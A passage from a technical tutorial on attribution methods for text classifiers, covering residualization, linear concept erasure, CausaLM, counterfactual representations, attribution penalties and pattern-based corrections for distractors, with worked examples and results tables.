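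## Removing a known signal without flipping gradients

Gradient flipping trains two prediction heads against each other, which can make training unstable and can suppress useful words along with the confounder. Four other approaches avoid this adversarial training or move it to a separate stage. Residualization uses the confounder directly in the prediction, so the text does not have to supply it. Concept erasure removes the confounder from a representation that has already been trained. Counterfactual methods measure how removing or changing a concept affects predictions, and attribution penalties train the classifier to give chosen words low attribution scores.

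### Letting the confounder predict first

Suppose Acme's advertisements get many clicks whatever their wording. Residualization first predicts clicks from the brand, which is the confounder, then uses the text to explain the remaining variation. The traditional version uses two regressions, the second of which predicts the first one's errors, or residuals, from the text.

For their work on advertisements, Pryzant and colleagues built a neural version, the Directed Residualization Selector. A small feed-forward network takes the brand as input and outputs a preliminary score for each class, $\hat Y'$. The text enters separately as a list $t$, with a 1 for every vocabulary word or phrase it contains and a 0 for the rest. The network compresses this list into a few numbers $e$, joins them to the preliminary scores, and predicts the outcome again:

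$$e = t\,W_{\text{in}}, \qquad \hat Y = [\,e \;\; \hat Y'\,]\,W_{\text{out}} .$$

Both predictions have a cross-entropy loss. The loss on $\hat Y'$ trains the model to predict as much as it can from the brand, and the loss on $\hat Y$ trains it to use the text to improve on that prediction.

To find a word's contribution, the analyst splits $W_{\text{out}}$ into the rows that multiply $e$ and the rows that multiply $\hat Y'$:

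$$\hat Y = t\,W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out},T} + \hat Y'\,W_{\text{out},C} .$$

The first term is the text's share of the logits. Word $v_j$ reaches class $k$ through each hidden unit $i$, so multiplying the two weights along each path and adding up the paths gives its contribution:

$$M_k(v_j) = \sum_i W^{\text{in}}_{j,i}\, W^{\text{out},T}_{i,k} .$$

For example, "free shipping" might have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to two hidden units. If these units have weights of 1.0 and 0.5 for the high-click class, the phrase contributes 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 to that class. If their weights for the low-click class are −1.0 and 0.2, the phrase contributes −0.52 to the low-click class.

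Strictly, $M_k$ is the increase in the logit of class $k$, although Pryzant and colleagues describe it as the increase in the log-likelihood. The difference between the two classes' values, 1.32, is the phrase's effect on the log-odds. The $M_k$ values are also the gradients of the logits with respect to the phrase's entry in $t$. Because the brand enters the model separately, these gradients contain no signal from a brand-predicting head.

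The two routes are combined only by addition, so a word has the same effect for every brand. For example, the network cannot learn that "luxury" helps a jeweller but hurts a discount shop. Like the Convolutional Adversarial Selector, the network also needs a single linear layer between $e$ and the logits.

### When text and confounder are strongly correlated

Residualization runs into trouble if certain words occur mostly with certain brands. A linear example shows why. Let $T$ be the frequency of a phrase and $C$ the brand, both scaled to have mean zero and variance one, with correlation $\rho$. Suppose the outcome is $Y = \beta T + \gamma C$. Regressing $Y$ on the brand alone gives the coefficient $\gamma + \beta\rho$, because the brand also gets credit for the phrase it tends to occur with. The residual is $\beta(T - \rho C)$, and regressing it on the phrase gives

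$$\beta\,(1 - \rho^2) .$$

A phrase with a true effect of 1.0 therefore appears to have an effect of 0.75 if the correlation is 0.5, and only 0.19 if it is 0.9. The two-step version is conservative because it never attributes the brand's effect to the phrase, but it can hide the phrase's own effect. For example, if Acme's kettles do leak, "leaking" still loses most of its score.

The Directed Residualization Selector fits the text and the preliminary prediction together in its last layer, so it need not shrink effects in this systematic way, but its estimates become unstable when the two are highly correlated. In ordinary regression with both variables, a correlation of $\rho$ between them multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by $1/(1-\rho^2)$, which is more than five when $\rho$ is 0.9. If the word "Acme" appears in every Acme advertisement and in no others, every way of dividing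 the credit between the word and the brand fits the data equally well, and the division the model learns depends on its initial weights and the course of training. Pryzant and colleagues suspect that this kind of correlation explains why their regression baselines for real-estate advertisements picked words that were related to clicks but added little to what the brand already revealed.

They also removed the preliminary prediction to test what the first stage contributes. This significantly lowered the lexicons' $I(L)$, the measure of how much the words add to the confounders, but hardly changed the words' association with their class. The result is hard to interpret because each successful advertisement in the data had an unsuccessful partner with the same landing page, so the brand alone should have predicted very little.

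Residualization suits a researcher who wants one list of words for a whole dataset and knows the confounder's value for every text, provided the brands' wording varies enough to overlap. Unlike flipping gradients, it keeps the confounder in the model, so accuracy need not fall. However, the model needs the brand as an input for every prediction.

### Erasing a concept from a representation

Concept erasure starts from a trained encoder. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) look for a projection $P$ that removes a few directions from the representation $h$, so that no linear predictor can recover the concept from $Ph$, while the rest of $h$ changes as little as possible. They compare their method with the earlier iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

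INLP begins by training a linear classifier to predict the concept, such as the brand. The classifier's weight vector $\theta$ is a direction that reveals the brand, and INLP removes it by multiplying the current projection by

$$I - \frac{\theta\theta^\top}{\theta^\top\theta} .$$

It then trains a new classifier on what remains, removes that classifier's direction too, and repeats this for a chosen number of rounds. Each round removes one dimension from the representation.

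INLP can remove more dimensions than necessary. For a concept measured by a single number, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that removing the direction of the covariance between $h$ and the concept is enough to make linear regression useless for predicting the concept. INLP removes the direction of the best regression's weights, which generally differs from the covariance direction if the coordinates of $h$ are correlated. Some information about the concept then survives the first round, so further rounds have to remove additional dimensions.

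Linear adversarial erasure chooses the directions and the predictor together:

$$\min_{\theta}\, \max_{P} \sum_n \ell\big(y_n,\; g^{-1}(\theta^\top P h_n)\big) .$$

Here $y_n$ is the concept's value for text $n$, $g^{-1}$ turns the linear score into a prediction, and $\ell$ is the loss. The predictor is trained to minimize the loss, and the projection, which may remove $k$ directions, is trained to maximize it. This resembles gradient flipping, but the encoder's parameters stay fixed and only the projection is adjusted to increase the loss.

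For classification, Ravfogel and colleagues found no exact formula. Their algorithm, R-LACE, also searches over matrices that weaken a direction without removing it, which makes the problem easier to optimize. It alternates between a gradient step for the predictor and one for the matrix, and after each matrix step it replaces the matrix with the nearest permitted one. Ravfogel and colleagues advise using the smallest $k$ that maximizes the predictor's loss, to limit damage to other information.

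LEACE, a method from 2023, needs no such search. As Lemberger and Saillenfest, in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, explain, a representation hides a concept $Z$ from every linear predictor exactly when

$$\text{Cov}[Ph, Z] = 0 .$$

The projection therefore has to remove the directions in which $h$ and $Z$ vary together. A concept with two values has one such direction, the difference between the two groups' average representations, and a concept with $k$ values has at most $k-1$. Many projections remove these directions, and LEACE uses the one that changes the representations least, measured by average squared distance.

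### How erasure changes an attribution

If a classifier computes its logit from $Ph$, the chain rule sends the gradient back through the same matrix:

$$\nabla_h\, f(Ph) = P^\top\, \nabla f(Ph) .$$

Suppose $h$ has two coordinates and is the sum of one vector per word. The complaint logit has the weights $w = (2, 1)$, and the brand lies along $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, a vector of length one. The projection that removes this direction turns the gradient into

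$$Pw = w - (w \cdot u)\,u = (2, 1) - 2.0 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6) .$$

Gradient × input then gives these scores:

| Word | Vector | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 0 |
| leaking | (0.9, 0.2) | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| refund | (0.8, −0.1) | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| boots | (0.5, −1.0) | 0 | 1.0 |

"Acme" lies entirely along the brand direction and loses its whole score. "Leaking" lies partly along it, perhaps because Acme's kettles leaked, and loses 1.4. "Boots" had no effect before because its association with other brands cancelled its evidence for a complaint. Removing the brand direction leaves only that evidence. Erasing a direction can therefore give weight to words that the original classifier ignored, much as gradient flipping can.

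An analyst could also leave the classifier unchanged and project only its gradient. In this example the scores would be the same, but the classifier would still use the brand and the scores would not show it. If the layers after $h$ are nonlinear, the scores would also differ, because the gradient at $h$ is not the gradient at $Ph$.

In a transformer, erasure may not bring the score for "Acme" to zero. Erasure removes only the brand information that a linear predictor could recover from $h$. The gradient at the word's embedding passes through the whole encoder, so it can include effects of "Acme" on $h$ in directions other than the brand direction. For instance, the encoder may use the name to work out that "it" in the next sentence refers to a kettle.

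Nonlinear information can also survive. Suppose half of all Acme messages have the representation (1, 1) and half (−1, −1), while messages about other brands are split evenly between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the covariance between representation and brand is zero and LEACE erases nothing. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every Acme message and −1 for every other message, and a head with a hidden layer could learn this. Ravfogel and colleagues report that their linear method reduced gender bias even in deep nonlinear classifiers, so it can help in practice, but it offers no guarantee. In 2024, Lemberger and Saillenfest still called nonlinear erasure largely an open problem.

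With a linear head, the guarantee is stronger, because the zero covariance implies that the average complaint logit is the same for every brand. The spread of the logits can still differ, so one brand's messages may cross the complaint threshold more often.

Erasure makes the most sense when retraining the encoder would take too much compute, the classifier has a linear final layer, and the confounder falls into a few labelled categories. It assumes that the confounder lies along a few directions that the classifier uses for little else.

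### Comparing predictions with and without a concept

A concept such as gender appears in names, pronouns and many other words, so no single word's score measures how much a classifier relies on it. A gap between the classifier's average predictions for texts about women and texts about men may also reflect other differences between the texts. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved et al., 2021) estimates the concept's effect on predictions by comparing a classifier that has access to the concept with one that does not.

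They begin by giving BERT an extra round of pretraining, before it learns anything about the outcome. BERT continues with its usual tasks, predicting masked words and judging whether one sentence follows another. One additional head predicts the treated concept, the one to remove, through a gradient reversal layer. Another head predicts a control concept, a related property that the representation should keep, and sends back an ordinary gradient. The encoder therefore minimizes

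$$L_{\text{words}} + L_{\text{sentences}} + L_{\text{control}} - \lambda L_{\text{treated}} .$$

Without the control task, removing information about gender from BERT might also damage its information about race, and the estimated effect of gender would then include the effect of that loss. The adversarial training happens before the outcome head is added, so it does not compete directly with the outcome head's training. The treated concept and the outcome can still overlap, as in the earlier example of the leaking kettles.

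Feder and colleagues then train one classifier on the original BERT and another on the altered one. For each test text, they add up the absolute differences between the two classifiers' class probabilities, and they average these sums over all $n$ texts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_c \big|\,p_c(x_i) - p'_c(x_i)\,\big| .$$

If the probabilities of complaint, question and praise change from 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12 to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the effect for that message is 0.10 + 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.20. This measure sums absolute differences, so an analyst has to look at the signed differences to see which class the concept favoured.

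### How accurate the estimates are

To test the method, Feder and colleagues needed cases where they knew the true effect. They generated 33,738 sentences about people's moods from 42 templates, and made copies in which only the person's gender or race differed. For example, "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" became a sentence about Dan. The true effect is the average change in the original classifier's probabilities between a sentence and its copy. They also deleted all the adjectives from product and film reviews, so that "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table".

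Each dataset came in balanced, gentle and aggressive versions. In the mood data, gender and race were almost unrelated to mood in the balanced version, while the correlation was about 0.07 in the gentle version and about 0.24 in the aggressive one. In the reviews, the correlation between the proportion of adjectives and a positive verdict was 0.06, 0.40 and 0.76, respectively. The table compares the true effect with three estimates: CausaLM's, a simple comparison of texts with and without the concept, and one that uses INLP to remove the concept.

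| Concept and version | True effect | CausaLM | Simple comparison | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 | – |
| Adjectives, gentle | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 | – |
| Adjectives, aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |
| Gender, balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender, gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| Gender, aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
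| Race, balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| Race, gentle | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| Race, aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates are never off by more than 0.04, which makes them accurate for large effects but less reliable for small ones. The estimate for race in the balanced data is over three times the true effect, so a value of 0.046 is poor evidence that a classifier uses race at all. The measure probably contributes to this overestimate. Two separately trained classifiers always disagree a little, and because the measure uses absolute differences, which cannot cancel, every random disagreement raises the estimate.

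INLP greatly overestimates the effects. Feder and colleagues suggest that it also removes information about the control concepts, which is consistent with its tendency to delete too many dimensions. However, they used INLP with its default classification algorithm, which may explain some of the overestimate.

No one can remove a topic from a text and leave it readable, so Feder and colleagues had no true effect to compare their estimates with. They checked instead whether the estimates were plausible. When they strengthened the link between a film-related topic and the verdict, removing that topic changed predictions by 0.605 for film reviews and by 0.267 for reviews of kitchen appliances. Controlling for a second related topic hardly changed the result for films (0.607).

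Two other checks don't need counterfactual texts. New classifiers trained on the altered representation predicted gender and the presence of adjectives only slightly better than chance, and did somewhat better on race and topics. They could still predict the control concepts, with a loss of 2 to 10 percentage points. Neither check rules out damage to concepts that weren't included as controls.

CausaLM requires a causal diagram, which states assumptions about which concepts influence which. If the treated concept causes another one, as a patient's depression causes a doctor's choice of treatment, the estimate includes both effects. The method works well when the concept is spread over whole texts, the analyst can name the related concepts, and there is enough computing power for another round of pretraining. It gives one number per concept, so it can supplement word attributions but not replace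 them.

### Changing a concept's value inside the representation

CausaLM compares a text that indicates a person's gender with a representation that doesn't encode gender. It is often more natural to ask how the prediction would change if the person were a man instead of a woman. Lemberger and Saillenfest answer this question by changing the value of the concept, here gender, in the representation.

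They split $h$ into a part $h^{\parallel}$, which lies in the few directions that vary with the concept, and the remainder $h^{\perp}$. For each value $z$ of the concept, they fit a linear regression that predicts $h^{\parallel}$ from $h^{\perp}$, using only texts with that value. To change a text's value to $z$, they keep $h^{\perp}$ and replace $h^{\parallel}$ by the prediction:

$$h_{z} = \big(\,W_z h^{\perp} + b_z,\;\; h^{\perp}\,\big) .$$

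The two-dimensional example shows how this differs from erasure. The message "Acme, refund, leaking" has the representation (2.3, 0.9), with a component of 2.1 along the brand direction and 1.3 along the other. Its complaint logit is 2.0 × 2.1 + 1.0 × 1.3 = 5.5. Erasure sets the brand component to zero, which leaves a logit of 1.3. Messages about leaks and refunds tend to have a high brand component whatever the brand, so the regression for other brands might predict 1.5 for a message with this remainder. If it does, the logit falls only to 4.3. The estimated effect of replacing Acme with another brand is then a drop of 1.2, compared with 4.2 under erasure.

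The procedure also leaves the classifier unchanged, so the result describes the one that the analyst wanted to explain.

The evidence for its accuracy is mixed. Lemberger and Saillenfest expanded the set of mood sentences to 40,000 and added a third racial category. They measured effects as half the sum of absolute differences, so their numbers are not directly comparable with those of Feder and colleagues.

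| Concept and training data | True effect | Estimated effect | Same mood predicted as for the real counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, balanced | 0.159 | 0.013 | 83% |
| Gender, aggressive | 0.225 | 0.280 | 72% |
| Race, balanced | 0.161 | 0.020 | 83% |
| Race, aggressive | 0.192 | 0.211 | 74% |

The estimates are reasonable for the classifiers trained on strongly correlated data, but they miss nearly all of the effect for those trained on balanced data. Lemberger and Saillenfest expected an estimate near zero for the balanced classifiers because these have no systematic gender or racial bias, but changing the words still changed their predictions. A new name probably alters the representation in many directions besides the ones that linearly reveal gender, and the method does not alter those other directions. A low estimate therefore does not mean that predictions will stay the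 same when someone edits the text.

They also used restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one aspect of the meal. Changing the food from bad to good raised the classifier's rating by 1.83 stars on average, and the estimate was 2.15. For service, the true change was 1.36 stars and the estimate was 2.02, which is too high by almost half. The estimates ranked these two aspects correctly and were closer for some other changes. The regressions were trained on only 1,755 texts.

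On the professional biographies described earlier, changing the gender in the representation revealed specific errors. Of the men whom the classifier correctly identified as interior designers after the change, it had originally classified 38% as architects. This makes the method useful for finding which group a classifier treats differently, especially when the text can't be sensibly edited. The method relies on the same linear assumption as LEACE and requires labelled examples of every value of the concept.

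### Penalizing unwanted attributions

All the methods so far need a labelled confounder. An analyst who has only a list of words that should not matter can instead use an attribution penalty, which adds a term to the training loss that grows when those words receive large attribution scores.

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez had annotators mark the input features that should be irrelevant, then penalized the squared gradient of the summed log-probabilities of all classes with respect to those features. They tested this on small images whose classes could be separated by either of two rules. Without the penalty, networks always learned the rule about the corner pixels. Penalizing the corners made them learn the other rule. When the penalty covered both rules, the networks did no better than chance, so it had changed which features they used and not just their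 gradients.

The summed log-probability is a composite output. With two classes, and $z$ for the log-odds of the first, its gradient is

$$\nabla \log p + \nabla \log (1-p) = (1 - 2p)\,\nabla z .$$

This is zero when $p$ is one half, whatever the word contributes to $z$. The penalty therefore has no effect on the closest decisions, which a brand name can most easily change.

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, penalize Integrated Gradients instead. The user chooses a target $t_i$ for the attribution $a_i$ of each listed word, and the training loss becomes

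$$L + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i \big(a_i^c - t_i^c\big)^2 ,$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy and $c$ runs over the classes. Words that are not on the list add nothing to the penalty.

Liu and Avci applied this method to a convolutional classifier that detects toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Identity terms such as "gay" are common in insults, and the ordinary classifier gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic, compared with 8.5% for "I am straight". They set the target attribution for identity terms to zero. The average attribution of "gay" on the test set then fell from 0.272 to 0.000, and the two sentences' probabilities of being toxic became 14.1% and 14.4%.

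For a broader test, they inserted different identity terms into the same toxic and harmless templates, such as "I hate …" and "Being … is wonderful". The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random toxic sentence above a random harmless one. The last two columns show the sum, over all the terms, of the gap between each term's error rate and the overall rate.

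| Training | Accuracy on real comments | AUC on templates | Gap in false positives | Gap in false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| One token for all identity terms | 93.9% | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attribution penalty | 95.8% | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Penalty added to a trained classifier | 95.5% | 0.925 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

The penalty almost eliminated the gaps without reducing accuracy. Accuracy is a rough measure here because about 90% of the comments are harmless, but the F1 score, which accounts for both missed toxic comments and false alarms, rose from 0.728 to 0.752. Training took 30 minutes instead of one because each update needs 50 steps of Integrated Gradients. With 10 steps, it took six minutes.

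Targets can also be positive. Liu and Avci gave known toxic words a target of 1, which made the classifier more accurate when it had only 1% or 5% of the training data. The advantage shrank with more data, as the ordinary classifier learned these words by itself. However, two insults in one comment can both score 1 only if other words score negative, because Integrated Gradients divides up a change in probability, which cannot exceed 1.

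### Low scores without independence

The main objection to attribution penalties is that a classifier can reduce a word's score and still depend on the word. Ross and colleagues state that constraining explanations changes a model's behaviour if the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully. A small example shows how this assumption of faithfulness can fail for Integrated Gradients.

Let $a$ be 1 if a message contains "Acme" and $b$ be 1 if it contains "kettle", and suppose the complaint logit is

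$$f(a, b) = 3ab^2 - 2ab .$$

The logit is 1 if both words are present and 0 otherwise, so deleting "Acme" from a message with both words removes the whole effect. On the straight path from the zero baseline, $a$ and $b$ both equal some number $s$ between 0 and 1. The derivative with respect to $a$ is then $3s^2 - 2s$, which averages to 1 − 1 = 0 over the path. Integrated Gradients therefore gives "Acme" a score of 0 and "kettle" a score of 1, so a penalty on the score for "Acme" corrects nothing. In real messages $a$ and $b$ are always 0 or 1, so the classification loss does not restrict what the network does between those values, and training can satisfy the penalty there. Gradient × input would detect this, because the gradient for "Acme" at the actual message is 1.

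A classifier can also switch to words that are not on the list. If a model number occurs only in messages about Acme's kettles, it reveals the brand just as well as the name does, but the penalty doesn't apply to it.

The template results partly answer the objection. They compare predictions, not attributions, and show that swapping one identity term for another in these short sentences hardly changed the predictions any more. However, the templates contain no substitutes for the listed terms and little context, so they do not test whether the model still relies on either in ordinary comments. Liu and Avci describe the penalty as a soft form of removal that does not completely delete the information about identity terms.

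They also point out that the classifier now disregards these terms even when someone uses one as an insult. A penalty is therefore most suitable when the unwanted words are few, easy to list and rarely informative in a legitimate way. If the words are never informative, replacing them all with a single token is simpler and removes any dependence on which of them the writer used. However, this replacement lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points in the toxicity experiment.

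## Reducing distractors and noise when no confounder is labelled

An analyst trying to reduce distractors and numerical noise usually has neither the confounder labels nor the list of unwanted words that the previous methods need. The methods in this section instead use statistics of the training data, extra copies of the classifier or additional gradient calculations, and none of them changes the classifier being explained.

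### A model that subtracts a distractor

A simple example of a distractor has two inputs, $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$. The outcome is the signal $s$, and the distractor $d$ varies independently of it. A linear model with weights 1 and −1 predicts the outcome exactly, because $x_1 - x_2 = s$. If $s = 1$ and $d = 2$, the inputs are 3 and 2, and gradient × input gives them scores of 3 and −2.

These scores add up to the correct output of 1, but the second input gets a large negative score even though $x_2$ alone carries no information about the outcome. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, trace this to the distractor's share of each score. With $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry,

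$$w \odot x = w \odot (s, 0) + w \odot (d, d) = (1, 0) + (2, -2) .$$

The distractor's two contributions cancel in the sum, but they remain in the individual scores.

The weights alone are not enough to locate the signal, because they have to change whenever the distractor does. In the earlier example, the count of "the" was four times the distractor, so its weight was −0.25 instead of −1, although the signal was in the count of "not" in both cases. Kindermans and colleagues also show that infinitely many ways of splitting the input into signal and distractor fit the same weights, so the split has to come from data.

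Their solution is to find the direction in which the inputs vary together with the model's output $y$. For a linear model, this direction, called the pattern, is

$$a = \frac{\text{Cov}[x, y]}{\text{Var}[y]} .$$

In the example, $y = s$. Because $d$ is independent of $s$, the covariance of $x_1$ with $s$ is $\text{Var}[s]$. The covariance of $x_2$ with $s$ is zero. The pattern is therefore $(1, 0)$. Multiplying the pattern by the output gives the estimated signal, $(1, 0)$, and multiplying this signal by the weights gives an attribution of 1 for the first input and 0 for the second.

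The calculation uses the model's own output, so it needs no labels. For the same reason, it does not remove confounders. If a classifier relies on "Acme", its complaint logit rises and falls with that word, so the pattern keeps the word. The clean result requires the signal and the distractor to be independent. If $d$ rises by 0.3 on average when $s$ rises by 1, the pattern becomes $(1.3, 0.3)$, and for an output of 1 the attributions are 1.3 and −0.3.

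### Whether the second input matters

Critics of gradient attributions regard the −2 for $x_2$ as an error. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) call inputs like $x_2$ suppressor variables because they influence a prediction without depending on the outcome. They count the scores of these inputs as false positives. A researcher who wants to know how unhappy customers write would be misled by a negative score for "the".

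Yet the model does use $x_2$. If $x_2$ rises from 2 to 3 while $x_1$ stays fixed, the output falls from 1 to 0. An attribution of zero would hide this dependence from a developer who has to predict what happens when a faulty program deletes every "the".

Although $x_2$ by itself is independent of the outcome, it improves prediction when combined with $x_1$. If $s$ and $d$ have equal variance, $x_1$ alone explains half the variance of the outcome and $x_2$ alone explains none, but together they explain all of it.

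Gradient × input describes how the model calculates its output, while the pattern describes how the inputs differ between cases with a high and a low output. Kindermans and colleagues themselves treat the model's function, the signal and the attribution as complementary information. The disagreement between the two sides leads to a mistake only when an analyst uses one description where the other is needed.

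### Patterns in deep networks

PatternAttribution, the method that Kindermans and colleagues built on this analysis, computes a pattern for every neuron. The analyst runs many inputs through the trained network and records what each neuron receives and outputs. For a neuron with weights $w$, inputs $x$ and output $\hat y$, followed by a ReLU, the pattern is

$$p = \frac{\mathbb{E}_+[x\hat y] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[\hat y]}{w^\top \mathbb{E}_+[x\hat y] - w^\top \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[\hat y]} ,$$

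where $\mathbb{E}_+$ is the average over the inputs that activate the neuron. The numerator resembles the covariance above, and the denominator scales the pattern so that $w^\top p = 1$. The backward pass then uses $w \odot p$ in place of $w$, which shrinks weights that mainly cancel distractors.

Kindermans and colleagues found that learned directions in the image classifier VGG16 captured more of the information in the neurons' inputs than the weight vectors did. This suggests that distractors strongly influence the weights of deep networks too.

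PatternAttribution still fails where the output is flat, because the modified gradient is zero there. Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020), in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, therefore average the modified gradients along a path, as Integrated Gradients does with ordinary ones:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial^{(p)} f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial^{(p)} x_i} .$$

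Here $x'$ is the baseline, $m$ is the number of steps, and $\partial^{(p)}$ marks a backward pass with patterns. They tested the method on a network whose output rises with the signal up to 1 and then stays flat, with the same kind of distractor as above. The table shows each method's results on the linear model with $s = 1$ and $d = 2$, and on the flattening network with $s = 2$ and $d = 2$. The correct output is 1 in both cases, and the baseline is zero.

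| Method | Linear: $x_1$ | Linear: $x_2$ | Flattening: $x_1$ | Flattening: $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| PatternAttribution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Only the combined method passes Schwarzenberg and Castle's test, which requires a score for the signal input on the flat part and none for the pure distractor input. But its scores add up to 3 and 2 instead of 1. In the linear case, the method multiplies each Integrated Gradients score by the input's pattern value, so it removes the score of $x_2$ but keeps the distractor's share of the score of $x_1$. The method is therefore better for ranking inputs than for measuring their contributions.

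Schwarzenberg and Castle also ranked image patches for VGG-16 on 50,000 photographs and replaced the 100 highest-ranked patches one by one with their average colour. The classifier's confidence fell faster with their ranking than with the rankings from nine other methods, including both parent methods. They note that the comparison is conclusive only for methods without adjustable settings. It also doesn't directly test whether the ranking leaves out distractors, because nobody knows which pixels of a photograph are distractors.

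PatternLocal, the method of Gjølbye and colleagues, extends the idea to non-linear models by explaining one prediction at a time. It starts with a linear approximation of the model near the input, which can come from gradients or from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the predictions for altered copies of the input. It then converts the weights of this approximation into a pattern. For a linear model, multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs does this, up to a scaling factor:

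$$\begin{pmatrix} \text{Var}[s] + \text{Var}[d] & \text{Var}[d] \\ \text{Var}[d] & \text{Var}[d] \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \text{Var}[s] \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

On XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of synthetic images, Gjølbye and colleagues report that PatternLocal consistently outperformed other methods and produced fewer false positives.

These results do not show whether patterns improve the attributions of text classifiers. Transformers are particularly difficult because the formula for $p$ does not apply directly to attention. Kindermans and colleagues analyse neurons with fixed weights, but attention combines tokens with weights that change from text to text.

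### Gradients in directions the data never takes

Training determines how a classifier behaves on inputs like those in its training data. The gradient also has components along directions in which real inputs never differ, and training leaves those components largely arbitrary.

With one-hot inputs, part of the gradient is arbitrary. A network for DNA sequences usually receives four numbers per position, a 1 for the letter that is present and a 0 for each of the other three. Suppose the network has weights of 3, 3, 3 and 5 for A, C, G and T at some position. Because the four inputs always add up to one, a second network with weights of 0, 0, 0 and 2 and a constant term that is higher by 3 gives the same output for every possible sequence, yet its gradient at that position is lower by 3 in every entry. Genomics researchers remove this arbitrary part by subtracting the average of the four entries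 from each one, which gives both networks a corrected gradient of −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5.

The same correction is possible for text, where the one-hot vector has an entry for every token in the vocabulary. If $g$ is the gradient at a token's embedding, the gradient at the one-hot entry of token $v$ is $e_v \cdot g$. Subtracting the average over the vocabulary leaves the token $w$ that is present with a score of

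$$e_w \cdot g - \bar e \cdot g = (e_w - \bar e) \cdot g ,$$

where $\bar e$ is the average embedding. The correction thus turns gradient × input into a version that uses the average embedding as its baseline instead of zero. Its success on DNA is weak evidence for text, because it removes one direction out of four at each position of a DNA sequence, but only one out of tens of thousands with a typical vocabulary.

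*Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) looks for unreliable gradients without knowing which directions point away from the data. It builds on a theoretical result for two-layer networks whose training data lie in a flat, lower-dimensional part of the input space, called the data manifold. In these networks, the gradient components that point away from the manifold tend to be large and to depend mostly on the random initial weights. Two networks trained the same way from different initial weights should therefore differ in these components.

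Their method requires several additional classifiers, trained on the same kind of data from different initial weights. It computes the gradient at each word for all the classifiers and discards words whose gradient norm in the classifier being explained exceeds a threshold. It then ranks the remaining words by how closely their gradient directions agree across classifiers, measured by average absolute cosine similarity, and returns the highest-ranked words.

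Melamed and Caruana applied the method to a sentiment classifier for IMDB reviews, which represented each review as 500 words with 64 numbers each. About 6,000 directions accounted for nearly all the variation in these 32,000 numbers, so the reviews hardly varied along the other 26,000 or so. In a negative review of an action film, the ten words with the largest gradients were neutral, while the ten selected by the new method included those in "poor story" and "impossible plot". In a malicious PowerShell script, the gradient norm was largest for routine network settings at the start, whereas the new method selected commands that download, decode and run hidden code.

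This is direct evidence on text, but it consists of examples in which the selected words look plausible and includes no measurements showing that the classifier relied on them. The method may also discard important words. Bastings and colleagues found that the tokens that determined the label often had the largest gradient norms in BERT, so a norm threshold could remove these tokens.

Requiring agreement between classifiers can also hide faults in the one being explained. If only that classifier has learned to rely on an actor's name, the classifiers may not agree on it, and the method will give the name a low rank even though a developer looking for faults would want to see it. Agreement also occurs by chance, since two random directions in 64 dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.10. The method ignores the sign of the similarity, so its ranking does not show which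 class a word supports.

### Saturated stretches of an integration path

Integrated Gradients also averages gradients from parts of the path where the output hardly changes. At each step, the tokens' contributions add up to the change in the output, so on these flat stretches they nearly cancel, though individual contributions can still be large. A flat stretch could add 0.4 to the score of "refund" and subtract 0.4 from that of "thanks" without affecting the total. In image classifiers, such stretches contribute a disproportionate share of the attribution.

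Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, reduce their influence by distributing the output change at each step among the inputs. Their method, ERIG, computes the gradient $g$ at every point $k$ of the path, turns its squared entries into positive weights that add up to one, and multiplies these by the change in the output since the previous point, $\delta f^{(k)}$:

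$$\text{ERIG}_i = \sum_k \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}\; \delta f^{(k)} .$$

A step on a flat stretch adds almost nothing, because $\delta f^{(k)}$ is close to zero. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly each change is distributed. A high temperature makes the weights nearly equal and less sensitive to sudden jumps in the gradient, while a low one concentrates them on the inputs with the largest gradients. Myana and colleagues found that $\tau = 3$ worked well for several image classifiers.

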